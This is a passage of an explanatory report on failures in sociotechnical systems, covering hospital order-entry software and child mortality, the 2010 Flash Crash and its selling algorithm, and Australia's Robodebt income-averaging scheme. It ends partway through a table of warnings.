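One of the ten concerned doses. Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 20 or 30 mg, but the pharmacy stocks it in 10 mg units. The ordering screen shows 10 mg because it lists what the pharmacy stocks. A junior doctor who has never prescribed the drug takes the list for medical guidance and orders 10 mg, so the patient gets half the usual dose or less. The list is accurate, but nobody had told the doctors that it showed only what was in stock. In the previous three months, 73 per cent of them had used the screen to find the low dose of an unfamiliar drug.

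Another problem concerned antibiotics. To prevent overuse, the hospital required a specialist's approval, which generally lasted three days. On the second day, staff put a reminder sticker on the patient's paper chart. The sticker would have worked when doctors wrote their orders on paper, but they now ordered on a screen and often did not open the chart. On the third day the approval ran out and the drug stopped, with no warning on the screen. A doctor who noticed later could not tell whether a colleague had stopped the drug on purpose, so some gaps in treatment went on indefinitely. In the survey, 83 per cent of the junior doctors had seen an accidental gap in the previous three months.

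If an intern waited until after midnight to enter an evening order for drugs at 7 a.m. "tomorrow", the drugs arrived a day late. Entering a new dose did not cancel the old one, so a patient could receive both. A doctor might need to look through 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs.

Depending on the problem, between 22 and 55 per cent of the doctors surveyed reported it at least a few times a week, although the abstract gives the impression that three quarters met each problem at least weekly. Koppel and colleagues also counted opportunities for error, not injuries, and had no paper-based hospital for comparison, so they could not say whether the software did more harm than good. Critics quoted by American Medical News (2005) objected that the system dated from the late 1960s and that the one hospital in the study no longer used it. That objection is fair for the small print and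 monochrome screens, but has less force for the stock list or the sticker, which could mislead doctors in any hospital whose departments keep separate records. Wrong doses and duplicate orders were also among the most frequent problems in *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, a later analysis of 2,522 medication errors.

### Pittsburgh

Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh switched to Cerner's ordering software over six days in October 2002. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) set out to test whether the switch had saved lives. They studied 1,942 children whom other hospitals had sent to Pittsburgh for specialised care in the 13 months before the switch and the five months after it. The death rate rose from 2.80 per cent (39 of 1,394 children) to 6.57 per cent (36 of 548), compared with about 15 deaths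 expected among those 548 at the earlier rate.

Calculated from the raw figures, the odds of death rose by a factor of about 2.4. When Han and colleagues adjusted for other variables associated with death, the factor rose to 3.28 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). As far as the hospital's data could show, the rise in deaths after the switch was not simply due to the children being sicker.

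The likeliest explanation is delay. Before the switch, doctors could write orders while a child was still on the way, and a nurse could take drugs from a dispensing cabinet near the bed. Afterwards, a drug reached the child only by the following route:

1. The child arrived, and staff registered the child in the admissions system. Until then the software accepted no orders.
2. A doctor left the bedside for a computer. Carcillo told Relias Media, in *Study*, that an order which used to take seconds could now take 10 to 20 clicks. The hospital had no working order sets, which are ready-made bundles of orders for common emergencies.
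3. A nurse activated the order on the computer.
4. The central pharmacy, which had replaced a smaller one nearer the ward, reviewed the order and sent the drug.

If the child then got worse and needed something else, the doctor might have to wait, because the record was locked while the pharmacist was using it. Most of these steps exist to catch mistakes, and they may be worth having for a patient who can wait twenty minutes. Carcillo thought the software suited an ordinary ward but should not have been the only way to get drugs for children who needed many quickly.

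The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006) notes that another team at the same hospital had found that injuries from drugs fell significantly after the switch. The software seems to have done what its buyers most wanted, even though more of these children died.

### Seattle and Stanford

Seattle Children's Hospital installed the same system in 2003. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) compared death rates across all 2,533 intensive care admissions in the 13 months before and the 13 months after. The rate fell from 4.22 to 3.46 per cent, which could be due to chance. Among the 284 children transferred from other hospitals, it fell from 9.6 to 6.29 per cent, which works out to 12 deaths among 125 children before and 10 among 159 after.

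Those numbers are small. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from 0.26 to 1.5, so Seattle could have had a modest rise without detecting it, but a rise as large as Pittsburgh's is very unlikely.

The Stanford result came from Christopher Longhurst and colleagues at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital, which began using Cerner's software in 2007. They studied nearly 100,000 discharges from 2001 to 2009 and used data from 42 similar hospitals to estimate expected deaths. The hospital's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010) reports a 20 per cent fall in mortality, or about 36 fewer deaths in 18 months. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.8 to 40 per cent.

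| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of use | October 2002 | 2003 | 2007 |
| Patients studied | Children sent from other hospitals | All intensive care admissions | All discharges |
| Follow-up | 5 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| Deaths | Rose from 2.80% to 6.57% | 4.22% before, 3.46% after (may be chance) | Fell by about 20% after adjustment |

### How far to trust a before-and-after comparison

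A comparison of this kind includes the effects of everything else that changed at about the same time as the software. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006) lists five changes in Pittsburgh: computerized order entry, a ban on orders before arrival, a move to a central pharmacy, greater distance between doctors and nurses while orders were being written, and new roles for staff. Because all five started together, nobody can separate their effects. Han and colleagues wrote that their design could not establish cause and effect. They did check whether winter explained the rise in mortality by comparing the five months with the same months a year earlier, and the rise was still there.

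Stanford's fall in deaths is also hard to attribute to the software alone. Longhurst acknowledged that the hospital had also changed its intensive care staffing, set up rapid response teams and started a training programme for new nurses. He told Healthcare Innovation, in *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), that the team decided to publish once it had 18 months of falling mortality. A hospital whose deaths had risen might have waited, or not published at all. This makes it hard to interpret *Effect of electronic records on mortality*, a systematic review of electronic records in general, in which 23 of 54 results show a significant fall in deaths, 29 no significant change and two a significant rise. Pittsburgh's result is plainly unusual among published ones, but we can't tell from these how often hospitals have similar trouble and never publish.

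In *Impact of CPOE on Mortality Rates*, Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues asked seven experts about the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies. They concluded that the studies do not contradict each other and are almost impossible to compare, because both the research and the installation of the software differed so much.

The differences between the Seattle and Pittsburgh installations are informative because Seattle's leaders had talked to Pittsburgh's before they started. Del Beccaro and colleagues explain that Seattle prepared standard order sets, told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face, and kept a way to get drugs in an emergency without the software.

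 That is very close to a list of what had gone wrong in Pittsburgh.

### Where the fault lay

Longhurst's answer was "it's not the software, it's how you implement it". The contrast with Seattle partly supports this, because if Cerner's product raised death rates wherever hospitals used it, Seattle should have seen a rise too. An earlier case is clearer. A 2004 paper by Aarts and Berg, listed in OHSU's *CPOE Bibliography* (2019), compared two Dutch hospitals that ran TDS, the system in Koppel's study, on the same computer. It failed in the academic hospital and succeeded in the regional one.

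But Longhurst was in charge of clinical computing at Stanford, which had customised Cerner's software "a tremendous amount", so the hospitals were not all running the same software. The slogan also depends on a clear boundary between the software and the hospital's practices, but the ban on orders before arrival was both a rule in the program and a hospital policy. A vendor that delivers a product without emergency order sets to a hospital that will switch over in six days plays some part in the outcome.

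The strict version of the avoidability test requires an existing alternative. Pittsburgh's system could count as misfunctioning under this test even before Seattle had a better one, because Pittsburgh's own paper routine had let doctors order drugs before a child arrived. The new routine can be compared with the old one and not just with other software, so the delay was already avoidable in October 2002.

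Time may also explain the Stanford result. The hospital found no significant change in harm from drugs, which was already rare, but urgent drugs reached patients 20 per cent faster. Deaths fell there, whereas in Pittsburgh they rose even though drug injuries fell. In both places, changes in deaths followed the speed of treatment rather than the errors the software was meant to prevent. Longhurst offers faster treatment only as a hypothesis for the Stanford result, and also suggests that doctors may have made better decisions because they could see nurses' notes without going to the bedside.

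### The unsigned order

Pittsburgh's nurses could no longer use the dispensing cabinet to make up for slow orders. Hospitals depend on many such arrangements, some of which are against the rules. A workaround is a way of getting work done that departs from the official procedure. For example, nurses in the chemotherapy clinic placed unsigned orders when a consultant had forgotten to order a patient's drugs. Dobson and colleagues regard workarounds as a form of error recovery. They found workarounds so common that they consider them fundamental to how dependable such systems are.

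A secure system that accepted orders only from consultants would refuse the nurse's order, so the pharmacy would never see it. Unless the nurse could find the consultant in time, the clinic would cancel the session. With a paper order, a pharmacist could notice the missing signature, recognise that the order was still worth acting on, and get it signed later.

The program could let a nurse enter a provisional order, which the pharmacy could prepare but not release until the consultant signed. Without such a feature, Dobson and colleagues expect staff to find another workaround. If they borrowed a consultant's password, the result would be worse than the unsigned form, because the record would show that a consultant had made the decision when none had.

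Workarounds cause problems even when they help. In the hospital that Koppel and colleagues studied, nurses had to stop the drug round, find a free terminal and log in to record a dose, so they entered up to 60 per cent of doses later, often at the end of the shift. Doctors who needed the true time of a dose had to find the nurse. Because staff worked around the software's problems, managers had less reason to think anything was wrong.

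### Interactive sociotechnical analysis

Harrison, Koppel and Bar-Lev turned observations like these into a general model in 2007, which they called interactive sociotechnical analysis. Their main distinction is between the software as its developers designed it and the software as people actually use it. The model follows how one turns into the other, in five kinds of interaction:

1. The new software changes the work. In Pittsburgh, it moved doctors from the bedside to a computer.
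2. Buildings, equipment and other computer systems affect how people can use it. In Koppel's hospital, only the pharmacy's computer gave warnings about drug interactions, so pharmacists had to telephone the doctors.
3. The organisation's rules, ranks and habits affect how people choose to use it. At one academic hospital, junior doctors needed a specialist's review for certain antibiotics, but the software did not enforce this. Some of them waited until the specialists had gone off duty and then placed the order.
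4. That use changes the organisation. The specialists still had the authority to review antibiotics on paper, but they had lost some of it in practice.
5. People's reactions lead the hospital to redesign the software, for example by blocking those orders at night. The new version then changes the work again, and the sequence starts over.

The last step makes the model more than a list of things to check. For example, one nursing home programmed its system to block any dose above a normal limit, to prevent overdoses. Nurses who wanted a larger dose ordered several smaller ones. A manager who looked only at the software would see a block that worked every time. The home would need another rule to deal with the split orders, and staff would respond to that rule too. In a statement from Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, Harrison and Koppel said that introducing health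 information technology "is not like adding a fax machine".

The model is better for identifying where problems might arise in a hospital than for predicting how serious they will be. It would have drawn attention to the registration rule in Pittsburgh, but it can't be used to estimate whether the rule would delay care by seconds or lead to deaths. Someone would have had to time an emergency order on the new system before the old one was switched off.

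### Warnings that nobody reads

Doctors who see too many alerts stop paying attention to them, which researchers call alert fatigue. *Exploring Workarounds Related to Electronic Health Record System Usage* attributes this to an overload of alerts with low specificity, meaning that many of them flag safe orders.

Low specificity is hard to avoid when dangerous orders are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 orders are dangerous, and the rules flag nine of them along with one in ten of the 990 safe orders. Doctors then see 108 warnings, of which 99 are needless. A doctor who learns, correctly, that warnings can usually be ignored will sooner or later ignore one of the nine. Now suppose the hospital drops its least useful rules, so that the system flags only eight dangerous orders but just 20 safe ones. If doctors read the warnings when there are 28 but click through them when there are 108, patients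 are better off with the new rules, even though the system misses one more dangerous order.

The timing of warnings also matters. In the hospital Koppel studied, the allergy warning appeared only after the doctor had placed the order, when changing it meant cancelling and starting again. Some doctors scrolled past the warning, and told the researchers that late warnings encouraged them to leave allergies to the pharmacist. The doctors' check was weaker because they knew the pharmacist would also check, so the two checks were not independent.

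Staff can also use alerts in ways their designers did not plan. Some deliberately order the wrong drug because the warning will suggest the right one.

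## The 2010 Flash Crash and the selling algorithm

Managers at each of the children's hospitals could change both the ordering software and the routine around it. Nobody has that power over a financial market, because the trading programs belong to rival firms. In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply within minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The official account starts with a program that was selling exactly as its owner had instructed.

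### The order and the rule

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and is worth 50 dollars times the index. An investor who owns shares and fears their price will fall can hedge by selling E-minis, so that a gain on the contracts makes up for a loss on the shares.

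Selling many contracts at once pushes the price down, because the seller uses up the highest bids and has to accept lower ones. Large investors therefore use execution algorithms, which divide an order into small pieces and release them gradually.

The seller on 6 May was a mutual fund company, which the press named as Waddell & Reed. It wanted to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, as a hedge. The American regulators for futures and shares, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the seller's algorithm in a joint report that September. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote the algorithm's rule, which was to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

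The selling algorithm was meant to hedge the shares at a reasonable price. It used trading volume as a proxy for the market's ability to absorb the sales, which is usually fair because heavy trading tends to mean plenty of buyers. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where all E-minis trade, called the orders legitimate and consistent with market practice.

### The afternoon of 6 May

News of the Greek debt crisis had made traders nervous all day, and there were fewer offers to buy than usual. The regulators' report gives this sequence, in New York time:

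- **2:32.** The algorithm started selling. Some of the buyers were high-frequency firms, whose programs buy and resell within seconds and hold very little at any time. They built up about 3,300 contracts.
- **2:41 to 2:44.** These firms sold about 2,000 contracts on balance to reduce their holdings. In the process they traded nearly 140,000.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** They traded more than 27,000 contracts in fourteen seconds, about half of all trading, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.
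- **2:45:28.** Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buying orders remained, under 1 per cent of the level that morning. The E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent since 2:32. The exchange's computer paused trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33.** Trading resumed and the price began to rise. It gained 6.4 per cent in 23 minutes.

The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it sold the rest during the recovery. Individual shares were still falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below the securities' 2:40 prices. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from about 40 dollars to one cent and recovered within minutes.

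### Volume without buyers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that traders exchange 50,000 contracts in one minute, so the rule sells 4,500 in the next. High-frequency firms then start passing the same contracts among themselves, and volume rises to 150,000. The rule now sells 13,500, although no new traders who want to keep a contract have arrived.

The algorithm's own sales also add to the volume that sets its next sales. Let *B* be the trading each minute that has nothing to do with the algorithm, and suppose that each contract it sells changes hands *k* times before reaching a buyer who keeps it. Volume in minute *t* is then

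$$V_t = B + 0.09\,k\,V_{t-1}$$

and it settles at $B/(1-0.09k)$ as long as *k* is below about 11. With *B* at 50,000, volume settles at about 55,000 if every contract goes straight to a lasting buyer, 91,000 if each changes hands five times, and 500,000 if each changes hands ten times. Above eleven, sales grow every minute until the order runs out. Real traders are not this regular, but the model shows that a rule which is harmless among patient buyers can run away when the buyers are quick to resell.

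The real numbers were smaller but moved in the same direction. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) gives the trading volume for each five-minute interval, so one can estimate how fast the rule would have sold.

| Time | Contracts traded per minute | 9 per cent of that |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30–2:35 | 14,800 | 1,300 |
| 2:35–2:40 | 32,300 | 2,900 |
| 2:40–2:45 | 49,500 | 4,500 |
| 2:45–2:50 | 55,200 | 5,000 |

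So the rule called for more than three times as much selling just before the bottom as at the start, while the price was falling and buyers were leaving. The middlemen could not have absorbed the order. Kirilenko and colleagues found, in the version of their paper accepted by the *Journal of Finance*, that the middlemen's combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on 6 May or the three days before.

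### Did the algorithm cause the crash?

The day after the regulators' report came out, CME Group replied that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and that more than half of them were sold while the price was rising. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales.

The first of these figures has the same weakness as the rule, because it measures the order against contracts traded rather than willing buyers. The last is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a rule based on the previous minute's volume falls behind when volume is rising. In a minute when trading doubles, it makes only 4.5 per cent of the sales. But the exchange was right that many others were selling. Kirilenko and colleagues grouped all the accounts that finished the day as substantial net sellers. Around the time prices hit their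 low, this group sold 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, at least twice what the rule called for.

Some traders interviewed for Euromoney's *Securities trading* also doubted that the fund's sale caused the crash. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported the seller's defence that the market normally absorbs a hedge of this size easily. The speed of the sale may have mattered more than its size. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) compared the falls in several crashes with those predicted from the amount sold, and found that the 2010 fall was somewhat larger than predicted, perhaps because the selling was too rapid.

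Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade over the four days to test a theory popular in 2010, that high-frequency programs had gone out of control. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts, which made about a third of all trades by volume on the three days before the crash. In an ordinary second when the price rose by one step, these accounts together bought about 32 more contracts than in a second when it did not move. Slower middlemen bought as prices fell and sold as they rose. The researchers found almost no change in the high-frequency accounts' behaviour while prices were falling during the crash.

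High-frequency traders did not suddenly change their behaviour, but their usual behaviour could still have done harm. They often took the last few contracts available at a price, just before the price moved. On a calm day this only speeds up small price movements, but in a falling market it can speed up the fall. The 2014 revision of the paper therefore concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The journal version kept to the narrower finding that their trading pattern did not change.

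This account is hard to check independently because the trading records are confidential, and the researchers thought it unlikely that anyone would ever be able to validate their results. The regulators' report relied partly on an early draft of the paper, so its agreement with the paper adds little independent support.

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen looked for the cause in the links between markets. A fund called SPY tracks the same index as the E-mini, so the two should have the same price after adjusting for size. If the E-mini becomes cheaper, arbitrageurs buy it and sell SPY, which connects a large E-mini seller with buyers in the other market. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, explains that when this trade breaks down, "a large seller only meets local buyers". Prices for the same shares on different exchanges began to diverge seconds before they crashed.

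At the widest gap, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, E-minis could be bought for over 1 per cent less than SPY buyers were bidding. Arbitrageurs would normally close such a gap at once, but they had stopped. Yueshen and Menkveld's paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, describes its evidence for this explanation as "suggestive". The explanation accounts for the lack of buyers better than the volume rule does, but it leaves open why the arbitrageurs stopped. Yueshen and Menkveld regard the seller as a victim of the crash, which they estimate cost the fund company between 98.6 and 229.8 million dollars, or roughly 2 to 6 per cent of the order.

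### The trader in London

In 2015 the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, with manipulating the market. His main technique was spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that other traders see more supply or demand than there is. On 6 May, Sarao's program placed sell orders above the market price and kept moving them as the price moved. According to a later statement by the CFTC (2016), these orders were modified more than 81,000 times that day and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders on display, but led to the sale of only 81 contracts.

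In November 2016, the CFTC (2016) announced that Sarao had pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), he had faced up to 380 years in prison, but a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he helped prosecutors identify other market cheats.

The plea established the spoofing, but not that it caused the crash. The CFTC said only that the spoofing "contributed" to an imbalance between buyers and sellers. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. The orders hardly ever became trades, so they added almost nothing to the volume that drove the fund's algorithm, but they could have influenced programs that read the list of waiting orders.

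Sarao's conduct could have contributed to the crash even though he had done the same thing thousands of times. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* argues that this repetition shows his conduct could not have caused the crash on that particular day. But someone can drop lit matches in a dry field for years before a fire starts, and the matches still helped to cause it. High-frequency firms could also use FindKnowDo's argument, since their behaviour was habitual too. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, had already concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

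### Coalitions of systems

Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues (2011), in *Large-scale Complex IT Systems*, use the crash to argue that software engineers need a different idea of what they are building. In their view, programs that different firms managed independently interacted to create conditions that none of their owners or developers foresaw, and no software bug caused the crash.

They call such a collection a coalition of systems. Its members work together, sometimes reluctantly, because each has something to gain. They may be competitors, they keep their information to themselves, and any of them can change its software or leave without telling the others. Nobody designs the coalition, so nobody can design reliability into it. Sommerville and colleagues think three assumptions of ordinary engineering are false here: that a system has an owner who controls its development, that technical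 reasons drive decisions, and that the problem has clear boundaries.

More careful study would not solve this completely. They distinguish epistemic complexity, which comes from not knowing enough about a system, from inherent complexity, which comes from relationships that keep changing while the system is in use. Better documentation helps with epistemic complexity. But even someone with the code of every trading program on the morning of 6 May would not have known which orders people were about to enter or how each firm would react to the others.

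A coalition also has no definitive specification, so engineers can't test its behaviour for departures from one. What, then, could a fault be?

The fund's program had no bugs in the sense that the code met its specification, but the specification left out price and time, and the company probably lost a great deal of money as a result. Given the aim of hedging at a reasonable price, this omission was a fault in the specification, and the people who chose the rule could have avoided it. According to the regulators, the same company had made a similar sale before, using traders as well as algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts had then taken more than five hours, whereas selling the same number on 6 May took about twenty minutes.

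It is hard to say whose intentions define correct service for the market as a whole. Buyers want low prices, sellers want high ones, and some firms profit from sudden movements. Most of them could still agree that a sound company's shares should not sell for a cent, so people can recognise an extreme failure without a specification. Agreeing on the cause is much harder. The 9 per cent rule, the high-frequency firms' quick resale and the arbitrageurs' withdrawal may each have been tolerable alone, and each firm can say that the others made its own conduct harmful.

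Safety rules can interact badly too. When a stock fell quickly, the New York Stock Exchange switched it to a slower form of trading to give buyers time to respond. It did this for Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and for Accenture at 2:46:10. Other exchanges had no matching rule, and CME Group's paper reports that orders went to those exchanges, where there may have been fewer buyers. Both stocks reached their lowest prices after the New York exchange had slowed trading.

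Stub quotes also contributed to Accenture's one-cent price. Some firms had a duty to quote a buying and a selling price at all times. When they did not want to trade, they met this duty with stub quotes, prices such as one cent or 100,000 dollars that they never expected anyone to accept. When the ordinary offers disappeared, only the stub quotes were left. Many private investors had told their brokers to sell if a share fell to a certain price, and these stop-loss orders were filled at whatever price was available. The exchanges later cancelled trades more than 60 per cent away from the earlier price, so a sale at half the earlier price still stood.

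Sommerville and colleagues overstate the lack of authority in one respect. Nobody owned the whole coalition, but CME Group ran the only exchange for E-minis and could halt all trading there, as its computer did at 2:45:28. In Leveson's terms, an exchange can constrain how programs interact without controlling what is inside them.

### Trading halts

The five-second pause began automatically when waiting stop-loss orders would have moved the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade, and the exchange then reopened with an auction. In 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues recommended using such pauses more widely because pauses make traders offer prices together instead of racing to sell first. The recovery on 6 May began as soon as the pause ended, which is encouraging, though nobody can know what would have happened without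 the pause.

The existing market-wide halts had not been triggered, because they required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index and it fell by about 9. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares stopped for five minutes on every exchange if their price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, which closed the gap that New York's rule had left. Regulators also banned stub quotes. In 2013 they began to replace the single-share halts with moving price limits, usually 5 per cent either side of the recent average price for the largest companies. If trading stays stuck at a limit for 15 seconds, it pauses for five minutes. The first market-wide halt now comes at a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500.

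These rules have had side-effects of their own. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* lists 24 August 2015 among later episodes of extreme volatility. The Dow fell more than 1,000 points in early trading that day, and the price limits set off nearly 1,300 halts, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. With so many securities halted or not yet open, arbitrageurs could not tell what the funds were worth, and some stayed out of the market when their trading was needed. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide halt took effect on four days. Prices did not bounce back as they had in 2010, because investors were reacting to real news that a pause could not change.

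CFTC staff examined 2.2 billion transactions in 16 heavily traded futures contracts from 2012 to 2017 and reported that sharp price movements were not consistently becoming more frequent or more intense (CFTC, 2018). However, the data start after the Flash Crash, so they cannot show whether automated trading had already made such movements more common by then.

Slower execution algorithms do not remove the danger either. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London, who meant to sell 58 million dollars' worth of shares, mistakenly created an order to sell 444 billion dollars' worth. The bank's controls blocked 255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm designed to spread sales over the day. It sold 1.4 billion dollars' worth of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order, and these sales briefly pushed several markets down.

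## Australia's Robodebt scheme and income averaging

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, one government wrote the rule, ran the software, sent the letters and collected the money, whereas no single body controlled all the trading programs behind the Flash Crash. The government's own lawyers had questioned whether the rule was lawful before the scheme began, but it still ran for more than four years.

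"Robodebt" is the popular name for an Australian programme that calculated welfare debts from averaged tax records. It had four official names between 2015 and 2019, according to Services Australia, which now runs the country's benefits system. At the time, the Department of Human Services paid benefits and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later investigated both departments.

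### The old checks and the new rule

The scheme's official purpose, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes it, was to find and recover overpayments to people who had apparently under-reported their wages. The government also wanted savings, and expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the scheme itself.

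Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight. Recipients reported their own earnings to Human Services, and employers separately reported each worker's pay to the tax office. Human Services had compared the two for years, but had treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the Royal Commission's overview, describes the old process. Staff chose about 20,000 files a year in which the discrepancy was large and an overpayment likely. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained unexplained, required the employer to give details. The department could raise a debt only after these steps.

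Robodebt replaced most of this with an automatic procedure:

1. Software compared the pay that employers had reported with the earnings that the recipient had declared.
2. If they differed, the department told the recipient to go online and explain.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided the pay equally among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. This was often the whole tax year, which has 26 fortnights.
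4. If the average was more than a recipient could earn without losing benefit, the department assumed that it had overpaid the person in that fortnight. It demanded the money back and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

Once the online system was fully running in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. It had previously investigated about that many cases a year.

### A false debt of A$5,525

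Suppose a worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the year's other 13 on benefits. The worker correctly reports no income while on benefits and receives the right amount. The employer tells the tax office that the worker earned A$26,000 that year, so averaging gives an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight.

Suppose also that benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. (Real rates varied.) On an income of A$1,000, the reduction would be A$425. The department would therefore conclude that it had overpaid the worker by A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in total. In general, someone who earns *Y* in a year and has no income during *n* fortnights on full benefit gets a false debt of

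$$D=0.5\,n\left(\frac{Y}{26}-150\right)$$

whenever *Y* is more than A$3,900. Averaging also makes the worker look poorer than they were while they had the job. But they claimed no benefit then, so there is no underpayment to set against the debt.

The rule gives the right answer for some people. A second worker who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, but claimed full benefit for half of it and declared no earnings, would owe A$5,525. The tax office would have the same annual figure for both workers, so that figure alone could not distinguish the honest one from the other. Annual pay is a reliable proxy for fortnightly pay only when earnings are steady. Exact dates of employment would have cleared the honest worker, because the software would have assigned all A$26,000 to the first 13 fortnights. But employers did not have to give the tax office dates more precise than the tax year.

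Students were especially likely to have uneven earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A student who finished a course in November and started a full-time job in December could therefore seem to have earned a salary while studying.

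Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme started. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Averaging therefore almost never produced the sum a person owed. The figure does not measure how large the errors were, because it counts a difference of a few dollars the same as one of thousands.

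### Reversing the burden of proof

Before Robodebt, the department had to establish that a debt existed, but under the scheme the recipient had to disprove it. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business or would not help, and some people did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits.

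Many recipients did not know they had anything to disprove. The department wrote to the addresses it had on file, which for former recipients could be years out of date. In two pilots in 2015, covering 2,600 people, about 60 per cent did not respond. Others correctly confirmed that they had worked for the named employer and earned the stated amount that year, but nobody warned them that the department would then average that amount. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

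These defaults make the department's main statistic hard to interpret. About 80 per cent of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 led to a debt. Critics called the other 20 per cent an error rate, which the department denied. But the 80 per cent included people who had never replied, so it counted everyone who had failed to disprove a debt, whether or not they owed one. The share of debts that were wrong could have been far higher than 20 per cent.

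### The digital cage

A digital cage is a system of software and records so rigid that officials act on the record even when it is wrong. *Dismantling Digital Cages* (Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe, 2022) takes the idea from Peeters and Widlak, who based it on Max Weber's "iron cage" of bureaucratic rules. In one of Peeters and Widlak's cases, an incorrect car registration left a woman with large tax debts at several public bodies. She could not find out who had made the mistake or which body could correct it.

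Once the Robodebt software had calculated an average, the department treated it as the person's income. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients could not see where it had gone wrong. Staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the first letters to make people respond online, and managers told compliance officers to send recipients back to the website. The website sometimes failed altogether or would not accept documents.

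The department could then recover a debt based on a wrong figure by deducting it from the person's current benefit, taking their tax refund or hiring debt collectors. In Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026), Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, describes losing A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017.

Nouws and colleagues assume that digital cages do not arise from political or strategic motives. Robodebt only partly fits this assumption. Some of the obstacles came from haste, since nobody had tested the screens with users before the launch. But leaving out the telephone number was a choice, and the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Robodebt better fits another of their findings, that designers concentrated on the technology and neglected the legal and moral basis for using it. This finding is based on only ten observed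 meetings of a group of Dutch public bodies and interviews with four project leaders, but Robodebt's designers made the same omission on a national scale.

Putting people back into the process did not solve the problem, because an officer who has to average the same annual figure will get the same false debt as the software. The manual version of the scheme in 2015 had also relied on averaging. After the public outcry of early 2017, the department required a manual step before the system could average anyone's pay, but over the next three financial years staff and software used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of debt calculations.

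### What the scheme cost

*Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate committee report, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled what others still owed.

The scheme caused psychological as well as financial harm. People told the Royal Commission that the accusations made them feel vilified and worn down. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths. Services Australia had no figures, and the Commission accepted that reliable ones would be difficult to collect. Staff suffered too, and one reported developing post-traumatic stress disorder after listening to suicide attempts over the phone.

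Robodebt also lost money. The government had budgeted to save A$4.77 billion over eight financial years. The scheme saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind up, for a net loss of about A$565 million.

### Who knew, and when

Officials and ministers received warnings throughout the life of the scheme.

| Date | Warning | Response |
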